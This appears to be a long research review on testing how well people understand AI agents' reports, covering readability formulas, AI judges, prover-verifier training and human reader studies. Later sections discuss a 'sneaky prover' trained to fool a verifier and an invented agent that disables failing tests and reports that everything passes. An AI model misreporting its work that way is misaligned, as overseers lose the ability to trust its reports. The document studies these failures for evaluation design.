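The agent's message about the gate has 25 words, 2 sentences and 32 syllables. Its grade is 0.39 × 12.5 + 11.8 × 1.28 − 15.59, or 4.4, which suggests that a ten-year-old could read it. The rewrite that explains the message by naming the upload check, the setting and the date scores 10.8, so the formula rates it about six grades harder.

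The rewrite scores worse because explanations need longer words and sentences. For example, "automatic" has four syllables, while "gate" has one. Swapping "gate" and "flag" would turn the message into nonsense but leave its grade at 4.4.

Formulas give some information about difficulty. *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) compared human judgements of five collections of English texts with 15 traditional measures and six based on language models. The judgements included comparisons between excerpts, labels such as "high school", and the school grade the material was for.

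The table gives the size of each correlation, which the team measured with Kendall's tau, a statistic that compares texts two at a time. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.36 means that the measure's scores order 68% of pairs the same way people did, compared with 50% by chance. Flesch reading ease is a related formula that uses the same two averages. The AI judge, Llama 3.3, scored each text from 0 to 100.

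| Texts | Flesch reading ease | Number of difficult words | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of scientific papers | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Excerpts from books and Wikipedia | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4's answers to "why" questions | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Human answers to "why" questions | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| School science explanations | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

Counting difficult words did better than the formula on three of the five collections, and the judge did better than both on all five. With other instructions, the same judge reached 0.73 on the human answers. But another program based on a language model, trained specifically to rate readability, came close to last because it put nearly every text in the same class.

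People's reasons for their judgements help explain the formulas' limits. In 90 cases that Belem and colleagues examined, people most often mentioned wording, which formulas partly capture. But they also mentioned helpful analogies and whether a topic belonged in primary school or university.

None of the five collections recorded whether anyone had understood the texts. The judge was predicting how difficult a text seemed or was meant to be, which is closer to perceived clarity than to comprehension. It also marked texts down for containing numbers and names, such as "The Barber of Seville". A judge that does this might mark down the rewrite for including strict_uploads and 9 October, the details a stranger needs.

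The advantage of language models largely disappeared when researchers measured how people actually read. In *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025) used eye tracking to record how easily adults read English. Formulas, commercial systems used in schools and leading language models all predicted this poorly compared with the word properties psychologists normally use to predict reading times. This held for both native speakers and people who learned English as a second language.

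### Word predictability

One such property is how predictable a word is from the words before it. People read predictable words faster, and a language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, so it can supply a measure called surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂(probability of the word, given the words before it)

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, so a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. After "I purchased a", the word "banana" has a lower surprisal than "cassowary". According to surprisal theory, a word's surprisal determines how much effort it takes to fit the word into the sentence.

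*Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty* (Timkey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory on sentences that mislead readers at first. In "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion", most people assume the hiker found a dog, and have to reconsider at "was". The control version includes "that" after "found", which prevents the mistake.

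The team tracked the eye movements of 368 people and calculated surprisal in 409 ways, using models of different sizes and designs. They estimated how reading times rose with surprisal in ordinary sentences, then used that relationship to predict reading times for the misleading ones. The table shows how much more effort the misleading versions took, averaged over three types of sentence.

| Extra effort | Readers | Closest prediction |
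|---|---|---|
| Time on the key word ("was") when the reader then moved on | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| Looking back from the key word | 92% more often | 8% more often |
| Looking back from the next word | 102% more often | 21% more often |
| Time before getting past the next word, when the reader looked back | 584 ms | 29 ms |

Surprisal predicted the brief pauses of readers who kept going, but did not predict most of the rereading. Even at a generous 12.4 milliseconds per bit, an extra 584 milliseconds would require a difference of about 47 bits. The highest surprisal of any word in the experiment was 25 bits, according to the model behind that rate.

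A different conversion from bits to milliseconds would not solve the problem, because words with similar surprisal took much longer to read in misleading sentences than in ordinary ones. Among words with a surprisal of 12 to 15 bits, the average time including rereading was 1,840 milliseconds in misleading sentences and 802 in ordinary ones.

Some researchers still think surprisal could account for the difference. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) argues that surprisal theory covers cases where readers change their interpretation of a sentence, and claims that a language model can be built whose surprisal explains the slowdown. Even if that is right, a tester who takes surprisal from an ordinary model will underestimate how much garden-path sentences slow readers down.

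Bigger models give worse estimates. Timkey and colleagues found that models with more parameters and more training data predicted smaller slowdowns. The largest model they tested had 12 billion parameters, so today's leading models were not included, but nothing in the trend suggests those would do better.

Oh and Linzen, in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, describe the same reversal in ordinary reading. In earlier studies, models that predicted the next word more accurately also matched human reading times better. Studies from about 2022 onwards found the opposite, because the more accurate models assigned high probability to words that people did not find predictable.

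Oh and Linzen blame two kinds of memory. A model retains far more of its training text than people retain of what they read, so it gives "Tupelo" a high probability after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", while many readers don't know where Elvis was born. Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion words, while an English-speaking child hears or reads at most about 100 million by age 12. A model also has nearly perfect access to the text in front of it. When a passage is repeated, models predict the second copy almost with certainty, but people don't speed up as much as they would if they remembered it word for word.

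The same advantage hides other sources of difficulty. People struggle with clauses in the middle of other clauses, as in "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", because they lose track of which animal did what. Language models' probabilities don't accurately predict how much this slows readers down. This matters for screening text because such clauses also reduced recall most in the contract experiments by Martínez and colleagues.

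The gap in memory between model and reader is even wider for an agent's message. A model that has just read the whole session may assign "the gate" low surprisal because the agent has used the phrase 50 times, but a newcomer has never seen it. A model without the session would probably assign high surprisal to strict_uploads in the rewrite, so a developer who rewarded low surprisal could end up removing the name of the setting.

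### AI judges

An AI judge is the most promising substitute because it can evaluate meaning as well as individual words. To replace human readers, it would have to predict what people with less knowledge will find hard.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested this ability by giving 21 models exam questions with the correct answers and asking how difficult students would find them. The questions came from a US medical licensing exam, the reading and maths parts of the SAT (a US college admission test), and Cambridge tests of English reading. Students had already answered the questions, so the researchers knew which ones were hard.

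The table gives rank correlations between predicted and actual difficulty, where 1 means the same order.

| Predictions from | Cambridge reading questions | Average of four exams |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4.1 (best single model) | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Average of the 21 models' correlations | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5, averaged over several role-plays | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1, averaged over several role-plays | 0.51 | 0.51 |

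In the role-plays, the researchers told the model to imagine a weak, average or strong student. Using a single role improved the predictions in some cases and worsened them in others. Averaging the predictions across roles helped, but Li and colleagues attribute this to random errors cancelling out rather than to realistic role-playing.

Combining different models also had limits. On SAT maths, averaging the predictions of the best 14 raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.66, the highest in the study, but adding weaker models lowered it. On the medical exam, adding models reduced accuracy from the start. The models agreed with each other more than with the students, and averaging cannot remove errors they all share.

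The main problem seems to be that models can't set aside what they know. More than 90% of them could answer 70.4% of the medical questions that students found hardest. When the researchers told a model to answer as a weak student, its score typically changed by less than one percentage point. Exam questions can be hard for reasons unrelated to their wording, so these correlations don't directly measure how well a model would judge a message. But a model judging the agent's message also has to estimate what someone without its knowledge would miss.

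AI judges may also favour machine-generated text. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected ratings of 100 stories by people and 100 by language models, without telling the raters who had written them. Human raters scored the machin­e-written stories significantly higher on two of 11 qualities and found no significant difference on the rest, while the AI judge scored them significantly higher on all 11. The judge also gave every machine-written story 5 out of 5 for fluency, originality and several other qualities, so those scores could not distinguish one model from another. The study used a single judge and concerned creativity rather than comprehension, but a developer comparing two models' reports would have the same problem if a judge gave nearly all of them full marks.

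A similar preference may explain a disagreement about scientific writing. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) examines abstracts from NeurIPS, an AI research conference, between 1987 and 2024. Traditional formulas show the abstracts becoming steadily harder to read. Six AI judges, each given three sets of instructions, produced readability scores that changed little for decades and then improved markedly after 2022, when AI writing assistants spread. The paper suggests that the judges respond to the smooth style of those assistants and give too little weight to hard words and complicated sentences. Without human readers, this comparison can't show which measure is right, and the paper recommends combining formulas with calibrated human judgements.

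An AI judge whose scores agree with people's on average may still make different mistakes. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, compared 17 small and medium-sized judges with eight people who had rated 1,600 news summaries. They estimated each summary's overall quality, adjusting for strict raters and for criteria on which high marks were rare. The estimates from people and from judges had a correlation of 0.37, which rose to 0.69 when only the expert raters and the larger judges were included.

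They then looked at how far individual ratings differed from what those estimates predicted. A large deviation suggests that a case is hard to judge. The rank correlation between people's deviations and those of the AI judges was only 0.09, and it was the same for the experts and larger judges. People had more trouble rating whether a summary was coherent, while the AI judges had more trouble rating whether it agreed with the article. A tester who sends people only the texts on which several AI judges disagree could therefore miss many of the texts that people find difficult.

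Developers sometimes have a model play the reader. The US National Science Foundation's article *What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities* warns about this "user simulation". In its example, an AI assistant's instructions for putting up a shelf might leave a person unsure whether to drill before or after finding the wooden stud in the wall. If the model playing the reader can follow the instructions anyway, the simulation won't reveal the problem. In a real case, the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, a model playing the patient named a relevant condition far more often than people did.

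### What should the judge be allowed to read?

*Superhuman Articulacy as an LLM Safety Target* argues that an AI judge that has read the whole session has no reason to mark down the agent's message for leaving out information from it. The judge's score measures how clear the message is to someone who has read the session, and almost no human reader has.

The models in the exam study changed little when told to imagine a weak student, so telling the judge to imagine a newcomer may not be enough. Withholding the session is more reliable. The judge could be shown only a random fragment, as a commenter on the post suggested, or, for a final report, only the message.

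A judge that sees only the message could still overrate its clarity by guessing what the terms mean. "Gate" is common software jargon for an automatic check, and a model that knows this may call the message clear even though it can't tell which check the agent means. Another commenter pointed out that people can come up with a plausible meaning for almost any odd phrase after the fact. It would therefore be better to ask the judge what each expression refers to and then check its answers against the session record. An answer of "some setting" for "the flag" shows that the message leaves something out, even if the judge would have rated it clear.

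A third commenter objected to having Fable explain things to Haiku, a smaller model from the same company, because a weak model and a person without context misunderstand different things. The small model may lose track of an argument that the person can follow, yet recognise jargon such as "the gate" that the person doesn't know. Some developers might still try a less capable model as the reader, on the theory that it would need more explanation, but training against it would then fix problems that people don't have.

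The post and its comments argue for these ideas but report no experiments on them. Other studies have tested related questions, with mixed results for weak models. In the exam study, the weakest models were the worst at predicting what students found hard, with an average correlation of 0.04 for the smallest version of Llama 2. But Oh and Linzen report that models match human reading times better when they have less training data or less access to earlier words. This gives some support to restricting what a judge can read, though reading time is not the same as comprehension.

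In a fairly simple direct test, two copies of the judge and a smaller model would each say what the referring expressions in 100 messages meant. One copy would see each message with its session, while the other copy and the smaller model would see only the message. Newcomers would answer the same questions, and the tester would check which of the three best predicted the messages and expressions that newcomers got wrong.

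### Correcting a judge with a few human results

A tester can use a judge without trusting it completely. The judge scores every text, people read a random sample of them, and the tester uses the sample to estimate how far the judge's average is off:

estimate = judge's average over all texts + average of (human score − judge's score) over the shared texts

Suppose a developer has 2,000 messages and wants to know what share of newcomers would paraphrase them correctly. A judge predicts this share for each message, and its average is 0.85. Newcomers read 100 of the messages. On those, the judge's average is 0.86, but only 0.61 of the newcomers' paraphrases are correct. The judge is too generous by 0.25, so the estimate for all 2,000 messages is

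0.85 + (0.61 − 0.86) = 0.60

Reordering the sum shows how much the judge contributes: 0.61 + (0.85 − 0.86) = 0.60. The judge lowers the human result of 0.61 by only 0.01, because its scores suggest that the 100 shared messages were slightly easier than the rest.

That adjustment makes the estimate more precise only if the judge's scores follow people's closely enough. The table assumes that human scores and the judge's scores each have a standard deviation of 0.30 across messages.

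| Correlation between judge and people | Approximate 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| No judge, 100 human results only | ±0.06 |
| 0.34 | ±0.07 |
| 0.50 | ±0.06 |
| 0.80 | ±0.04 |
| 0.90 | ±0.03 |

Under these assumptions, a judge with a correlation below 0.50 makes the estimate less precise than the human results alone. In the exam study, GPT-5's average correlation with students was 0.34. That was a rank correlation on a different task, but it shows why a tester should check the judge first. The tester can also reduce a weak judge's influence by multiplying the adjustment by the correlation. In the example, an adjustment of −0.01 would become about −0.003.

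The correction works only if the 100 messages are a random sample of the 2,000. Suppose half the messages are short and half are long, and the judge's scores are too high by 0.10 on the short ones and 0.40 on the long ones. The average error is 0.25, so the correct estimate is 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60. If the tester gives people only short messages to save time, the estimate becomes 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75, and the developer will think the messages are clearer than they are.

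The tester also has to repeat the human test for each new model that writes the texts, and whenever the judge or its instructions change. In the story ratings that Tutone and colleagues collected, a correction based on human-written stories would have been wrong for machine-written ones. The judge gave human-written stories an average of 4.43 for fluency and people gave them 3.44, so the judge was 0.99 too high. Subtracting 0.99 from the judge's average of 5.00 for machine-written stories would give 4.01, but people gave those stories 3.63.

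Training creates the same problem within a single model. If developers reward a model for high scores from the judge, the model may learn to produce whatever scores well, and the old correction will no longer apply. People then need to read a new random sample from the trained model.

The correction also applies only to averages. A judge whose scores are 0.25 too high on average may be right about one message and completely wrong about the next, so subtracting 0.25 from a single score doesn't show whether readers would understand that message.

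## What does making text easier to understand cost in accuracy, detail and length?

Making a model's reports easier to understand might lead the model to get more answers wrong, leave out details or write more. Two experiments on school mathematics suggest that a model is less accurate when it has to solve a problem and explain the solution in the same text. The evidence on detail and length comes from a few informal trials whose results conflict.

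### An accuracy cost in school mathematics

The *legibility tax* is the accuracy a model loses when developers train it to make its answers easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI demonstrated it with models from the GPT-4 family in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024).

Researchers first rewarded a model only for getting the right final answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

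The researchers then trained two models together. A *prover* writes solutions, and a *verifier*, about a thousandth of its size in the main runs, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The researchers train the verifier to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones.
2. They train the prover in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that get high scores from the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns rewards for incorrect solutions that get high scores.
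3. They add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training material, and both models start again from their original state.

The sneaky prover exposes the verifier's weaknesses. If the verifier gives high scores to any neatly laid out solution, the sneaky prover will produce neat but wrong solutions, and the next round will train the verifier to tell these from correct ones.

The prover writes a batch of solutions to each problem. If V′ is the verifier's score for one solution minus the batch's average, the reward in the helpful role is:

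- V′ if the solution is correct and V′ is above 0
- −V′ if the solution is incorrect and V′ is above 0
- −1 if V′ is 0 or below

A correct solution that scores below average therefore earns −1, while a wrong one that scores 0.5 above average earns −0.5. Rewarding a convincing wrong solution more than an unconvincing correct one may explain some of the lost accuracy.

To find out whether people benefited, the researchers asked 75 contractors to judge whether solutions were correct. The contractors had 45 seconds per solution and could not use a calculator, scratch paper, ChatGPT or the internet. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions. The researchers excluded four contractors who did no better than chance, and they report 15,983 judgements.

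As the model trained for correctness alone improved, people became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions. The decline was largest on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where readers most need to spot mistakes. Over the rounds of prover-verifier training, people became faster and more accurate. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions as well as they had judged the original model's, and the prover solved many more problems.

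Both comprehensibility and capability therefore improved over the original model. The legibility tax appears only when the helpful prover is compared with the model trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracy of about 60% for the helpful prover and about 80% for the correctness-only model.

The contractors read the solutions without AI help, but they judged whether the solutions were valid and did not restate them. A reader can spot a wrong sum without following the whole argument. The time limit also penalised long solutions, and the instructions warned that people might not have time to read everything. Some of the decline may therefore have occurred because the solutions were long, not because they were hard to understand.

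Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the loss in accuracy, because they trained the model to make its reasoning legible. They suggest letting one model reason without that constraint and training another to turn its reasoning into an explanation.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee tried this by training a solver only for correct answers, leaving it unchanged, and then training a second model, the translator, to rewrite its solutions. They rewarded the translator for keeping the solver's final answer and for getting a high score from a small verifier. As before, they also trained a sneaky version to get high scores for wrong answers.

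| Model | Correct answers on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3% |

Accuracy was 34.7 percentage points lower than the solver's with ordinary prover-verifier training and 0.1 points lower with the translator, so the new method removed more than 99% of the loss. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time.

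A translator that copied the solver's text word for word would keep every answer without making the text any clearer, so we can't tell from the accuracy figures whether rewriting helped. Kim and Lee ran no human experiments, and their evidence that it helped comes from the machine verifier and from sample solutions, which became shorter and more structured.

The ordinary method also did much worse here than in the OpenAI experiment. Kim and Lee suggest that their prover may have done poorly because it could not reason before writing its proof. If so, letting it reason first might reduce the tax without a translator. The models were also small and old. The solver and translator used a version of Llama 2 from 2023.

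Checking that a rewrite keeps the final answer is a weak test because the translator can reach the same answer with different reasoning. This doesn't matter to someone who just wants a proof they can check, but it does in an agent's report, where readers need to know what the agent did. For example, a rewrite of the message about the gate could keep the instruction to change a setting but invent a reason for it.

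Still, some users' experience suggests that agents can write clearly. One developer (atomic14, 2026) finds Claude's code and documentation "pretty good" and complains only about its messages. If a model can write usable documentation, it may also be able to write a usable report as a separate task.

### What Simplified Technical English keeps and loses

Users can also get plainer text by asking for it, without training a model. On 2 October 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy recommended asking for explanations in ASD-STE100, also called Simplified Technical English. Isshiki (一色), editor of the Japanese publication Deep Insider, reports that Karpathy sometimes asks for only about 80% of the standard because following all of it is too strict.

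*Pairing with AI #2* (2026), a programmer's blog post, explains that a European aerospace association developed the standard in the 1980s at the request of airlines. The airlines wanted aircraft maintenance documents that people could easily understand even if English was not their first language. The standard is a *controlled language*, which restricts the words and grammar writers may use. Its manual has 53 writing rules and a dictionary of about 900 approved words.

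People usually give models a shorter version. Isshiki's prompt asked for:

- short sentences, each about one thing
- the active voice
- consistent terms
- no strings of four or more nouns
- no more than six sentences in a paragraph

These rules address several common complaints, including stacked nouns and changing labels. But none of them requires the writer to explain an unfamiliar term. This version of the agent's message follows them all:

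> The gate hid the second retry. The nightly run uses the old baseline. The release will contain the fix only if the flag is set before Friday.

It is easier to read than the original, but a stranger still can't tell which flag to set.

*Pairing with AI #2* calls the effect on Claude Opus 5 "transformational" after a few days' use, and says the simpler style need not lose nuance. The post later added a rule to put the main clause first. In its example, "The behavior I deleted the comment about still holds" becomes "The behavior still holds", and a separate sentence mentions the comment. The grammar is simpler, but both versions include "the spec keeps it honest", which a newcomer might not understand.

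Two small trials measured how many facts remain when text is made easier to understand. Isshiki asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to list the facts about how new entries to a company knowledge base are approved. It then explained the same content in Japanese, following the rules above at about 80% strictness. Of the 99 facts, 95 were fully preserved, and the other four lost only details such as file names. The average sentence shrank from 41 to 28 characters, but the whole text grew by 14%, which implies about two-thirds more sentences.

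The other trial found a much larger loss. Isshiki reports that in August the developer Lucian Ghinda had Claude explain code in Simplified Technical English, and that these explanations left out 46.8% of the code-specific facts in the ordinary ones.

Isshiki suggests that the language and subject may matter, and that asking for 80% of the standard may prevent some losses. The procedures also seem to have differed. In the Japanese trial, the model had just listed the facts and could check its text against the list. In Ghinda's trial, as Isshiki describes it, the model explained the code under the standard, so it may have had to decide again what to include.

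Neither trial tested readers, so the percentages don't measure how much anyone failed to learn. Counting how many of the answer key's required statements remain is more useful, since a missing file name may be harmless. Adding 14% more text isn't a drawback if readers reach a correct paraphrase sooner.

Other formats can lose much more detail. Isshiki also asked for a diagram of the same process with no more than eight elements. The diagram showed the sequence at a glance, but eight elements were too few to include 99 facts. Isshiki found the text more useful for checking details.

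Asking for simple writing may also change the work a model does to produce an answer. The blog post *Simple writing hurts thinking* reports a test of GPT-5.6 Sol on six tasks, with and without the instruction "Answer in ASD-STE100". For the three tasks with source counts, the model used 286 sources in total without the instruction and 154 with it.

The same model judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and chose the ordinary answer all 12 times. On correctness alone, it chose the ordinary answer eight times and the simplified one once, with three ties. In one task, it reversed its verdict on correctness when the order of the answers changed.

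The judge had written both sets of answers, and none of its criteria covered whether a person could follow them. The drop in sources is more direct evidence, but one run of each task isn't enough to tell how much the number of sources varies by chance. The post recommends letting the model think first and asking for a simple explanation afterwards, as Kim and Lee did.

### What developers advise

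The sample instructions in Anthropic's guide to Claude Fable 5 also separate the work from the explanation. They allow shorthand while the model is working, but treat the final message as the reader's first look at the results. That message should begin with the outcome, then explain the one or two things the reader needs to do. It should explain each file, setting or other identifier in its own plain-language clause.

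The guide tells the model to "choose clear" if it has to choose between short and clear. To save space, the guide says, the model should leave out details that wouldn't change what the reader does next, rather than compress the rest into fragments. The guide says these instructions reduce the problem but gives no figures from human readers.

Leaving out an irrelevant detail saves the reader time and loses nothing they need, but replacing "the strict_uploads setting" with "the flag" saves only one word and can make the message useless. A length penalty in training rewards both kinds of cut. In the experiment by Clark, Martin and Mahowald, it also led a small model to drop the word "that".

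Prompting advice also has to suit the model. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends asking Claude Opus 5 to be concise because its replies are longer than those of earlier models. Claude Fable 5.1 writes fewer updates during long tasks, so the guide recommends removing any instruction to keep them brief. A general instruction to avoid formatting can make Fable 5.1 leave out structure that the content needs.

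### Comparing systems on accuracy and comprehension

A study can show the trade-off by plotting each system as a point, with the share of correct answers on one axis and the share of correct paraphrases by unaided readers on the other. One system is better than another only if it gains on one measure and loses on neither. Here are four invented systems:

| System | Correct answers | Correct paraphrases |
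|---|---|---|
| A: solver alone | 80% | 40% |
| B: solver trained to write checkable answers | 60% | 75% |
| C: solver plus rewriter | 80% | 70% |
| D: solver told to be brief | 78% | 35% |

C is better than A because it is equally accurate and more readers understand it. A and C are both better than D. Neither B nor C is better than the other, since C is more accurate and B is easier to understand. Adding the two percentages would put C ahead, but that assumes a point of accuracy is worth as much as a point of comprehension.

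The rule also has to allow for chance. A score of 57% on 1,024 problems has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so equally accurate systems will rarely get identical scores. Testers should decide in advance how large a loss to ignore, and give every system the same problems. Kim and Lee's solver and translator gave different answers to only about two of the 1,024 problems, so the difference between their scores is known much more precisely than either score.

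Averages also don't show whether readers understand the answers that are right. System A is right 80% of the time and understood 40% of the time, so between 20% and 40% of its answers could be both right and understood. The study should report this overlap, as well as how often readers correctly restate a wrong answer.

Detail and length don't need to be measured separately if the answer key comes from the source or the session record. Omissions then lower the share of correct paraphrases, and the time readers take reflects the effect of extra words.

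### When a clarity score becomes a training target

*Superhuman Articulacy as an LLM Safety Target* proposes a public test of how well models communicate. Developers would compete for high scores, and companies that supply training data could use the test as a template. But if developers train models on the test, scores could rise without helping readers, as can also happen when they train on an AI judge's scores.

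In an extreme version, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score, whether or not the answer was right, and ended each round when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. They then trained the verifier on samples from that round. Later verifiers were generally harder to exploit, but people were not significantly better at judging the solutions from later rounds. The human result comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected it.

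In another run, the verifier was a tenth of its usual size. One solution from that run included repeated offers to define "useful notations" and "useful concepts" to help the reader understand. The problem asked for a man's age, which was 45, but the solution's final answer was that he had paid 385 dollars.

A test that asks people to paraphrase a message is harder to exploit, because promises to explain don't help them restate the facts. But if the answer key comes from the message, a model can still raise its score by reporting only simple things. Human tests are too slow for training that needs many thousands of scored attempts, so developers would probably train against an AI judge and use people to check the results.

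### Can a clear falsehood score as well as a clear truth?

A commenter on the articulacy post objects that the most important safety failures occur when the truth is unwelcome. In those cases, the model can clearly state either the truth or a falsehood the user would prefer. A clarity score doesn't show which one the model stated, and may be higher for whichever the user accepts more easily.

The post argues that if models wrote well, poor writing would cause fewer miscommunications, so dishonesty would be a more likely explanation for those that remained. But this helps people detect dishonesty only when they notice a miscommunication, and a user who understands and believes a false statement has no reason to investigate.

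One reply is to score comprehension and truth separately. To test it, take the agent that disabled two failing tests to get its repair accepted. The reader needs to know about both the repair and the tests. The figures for these four messages are invented:

| Message | Readers who restate it correctly | True claims | Needed facts included |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The repair is finished and passes every test." | 19 of 20 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
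| "The repair is finished." | 19 of 20 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| "The repair is finished, but I disabled two tests that it failed." | 19 of 20 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| "Repair's in, two reds parked." | 3 of 20 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The objection is correct when comprehension is the only score, because the false message then gets the same result as the complete and accurate one. A separate truth score exposes the false claim, but it doesn't catch "The repair is finished", which is clear and true but doesn't mention the disabled tests. Detecting that omission requires a third score for how many of the needed facts the message includes.

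Separate scores are harder to use in training, because the developer usually has to combine them into one reward. If the reward is the share of readers who restate the message correctly plus the share of its claims that are true, the false message gets 0.95 + 0.5 = 1.45 and the obscure but honest one gets 0.15 + 1 = 1.15. A model that hasn't learned to explain the disabled tests clearly would get a higher reward for misreporting them.

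The developer could instead give credit for clarity only if every claim is true, so the false message would get no reward. Kirchner and colleagues tried a similar rule, which gave the helpful prover a fixed penalty for any wrong answer, however convincing. Training went less well than with the reward that put convincingness first, though they say they may not have found the best settings. They did not test the fixed-penalty version on people.

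Their main experiment gives some support to both the articulacy proposal and its critic. As the helpful prover's solutions became clearer, people got better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, so clarity can help expose honest mistakes. But in the flawed pilot, people caught fewer of the sneaky prover's mistakes in later rounds. Training rewarded convincing solutions in both roles, and it relied only on the problems' known answers to check that each solution was right or wrong, as the role required.

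A session record can similarly show whether an agent disabled tests, but not whether a design is sound or a risk is worth taking. The objection is strongest for those judgments, because without an independent way to check them, training for clarity could make false reports more persuasive.

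## How many readers does a study need, and how are they kept from using AI?

Researchers who say that people can understand an AI system's output rarely test this on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems' decisions understandable. Only 253 had phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract, and 128 of those (0.7% of the total) reported a test with people.

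The true share is probably higher, because the search would have missed abstracts that mentioned only a "user study". An earlier review that Suh and colleagues cite covered 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that only one in five had tested with users. The tests were often weak too. Of the 128 papers, 13 didn't report how many people took part, and in many, researchers just asked participants whether they found the explanation explainable, which measures perceived clarity.

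### Do online readers use AI?

Many studies recruit readers through websites such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, which pay people for short tasks. These readers work at home, where they can easily open a chatbot in another browser tab.

Crowd workers were using language models to do their tasks within months of ChatGPT's release. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise research abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% used a language model. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) followed up on Prolific that July and estimated that about a third did.

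The newest evidence is more reassuring. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of the studies they had completed. About 68% had used ChatGPT on at least one study, but it contributed to only 1% of their 712,930 submissions. Five percent of the workers accounted for 64% of the ChatGPT-assisted submissions.

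That 1% is an average over all kinds of study, but a paraphrase test resembles the summarising task on which a third of workers used AI. About half of the affected submissions included AI help with knowledge or thinking, which includes reading comprehension. The researchers also saw only ChatGPT use, although three-quarters of the workers regularly used another AI service. But they studied only people who used ChatGPT every week, so the figure could be too high or too low for Prolific as a whole.

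The choice of recruitment website matters a great deal. In summer 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on two sites and flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk for suspected AI use (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026).

A program can also complete a study with no person involved. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes one that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, including reading comprehension questions. The result shows that such programs can work, but it doesn't show how many are in use. In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), Rothschild, Barari and colleagues object that passing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a website that tracks its members over time.

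Attempts to count automated respondents disagree:

- Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, detected them in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere.
- Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found that between 6% and 41% of participants failed their tests for AI, depending on the website. Among people they tested in person, 2.4% failed.

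Prolific funded the first study and employs its lead author. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Westwood objects that outsiders cannot check Prolific's detection tool. Rothschild and colleagues, two of whom have worked for or advised Prolific, make a similar complaint about Westwood, who withheld his code. Both studies found the most problems on Mechanical Turk, so avoiding it is an easy precaution.

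AI help can hide a real difference between two texts. Suppose unaided readers would paraphrase version A correctly 70% of the time and version B 80% of the time. If 30% of the answers in each group instead come from a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, the scores become 76% and 83%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.

But AI help doesn't always raise scores. A chatbot can't tell a reader which setting "the flag" means if the answer is only in the agent's session. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67% of suspected AI users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others. The suspected AI users may have clicked through it carelessly.

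### What each defence lets through

**Supervised sessions** give the most control. In *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, participants came in person and used computers locked to the questionnaire. A locked computer doesn't stop someone from using a phone, so a supervisor still has to watch. On a video call, the supervisor can see the reader's face but not a second screen.

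Having readers answer aloud prevents them from pasting in a chatbot's reply. But they can still read the reply aloud, or have the chatbot explain the text first and then put the explanation in their own words. Unexpected follow-up questions make it harder to rely on reading replies aloud, especially in a live conversation.

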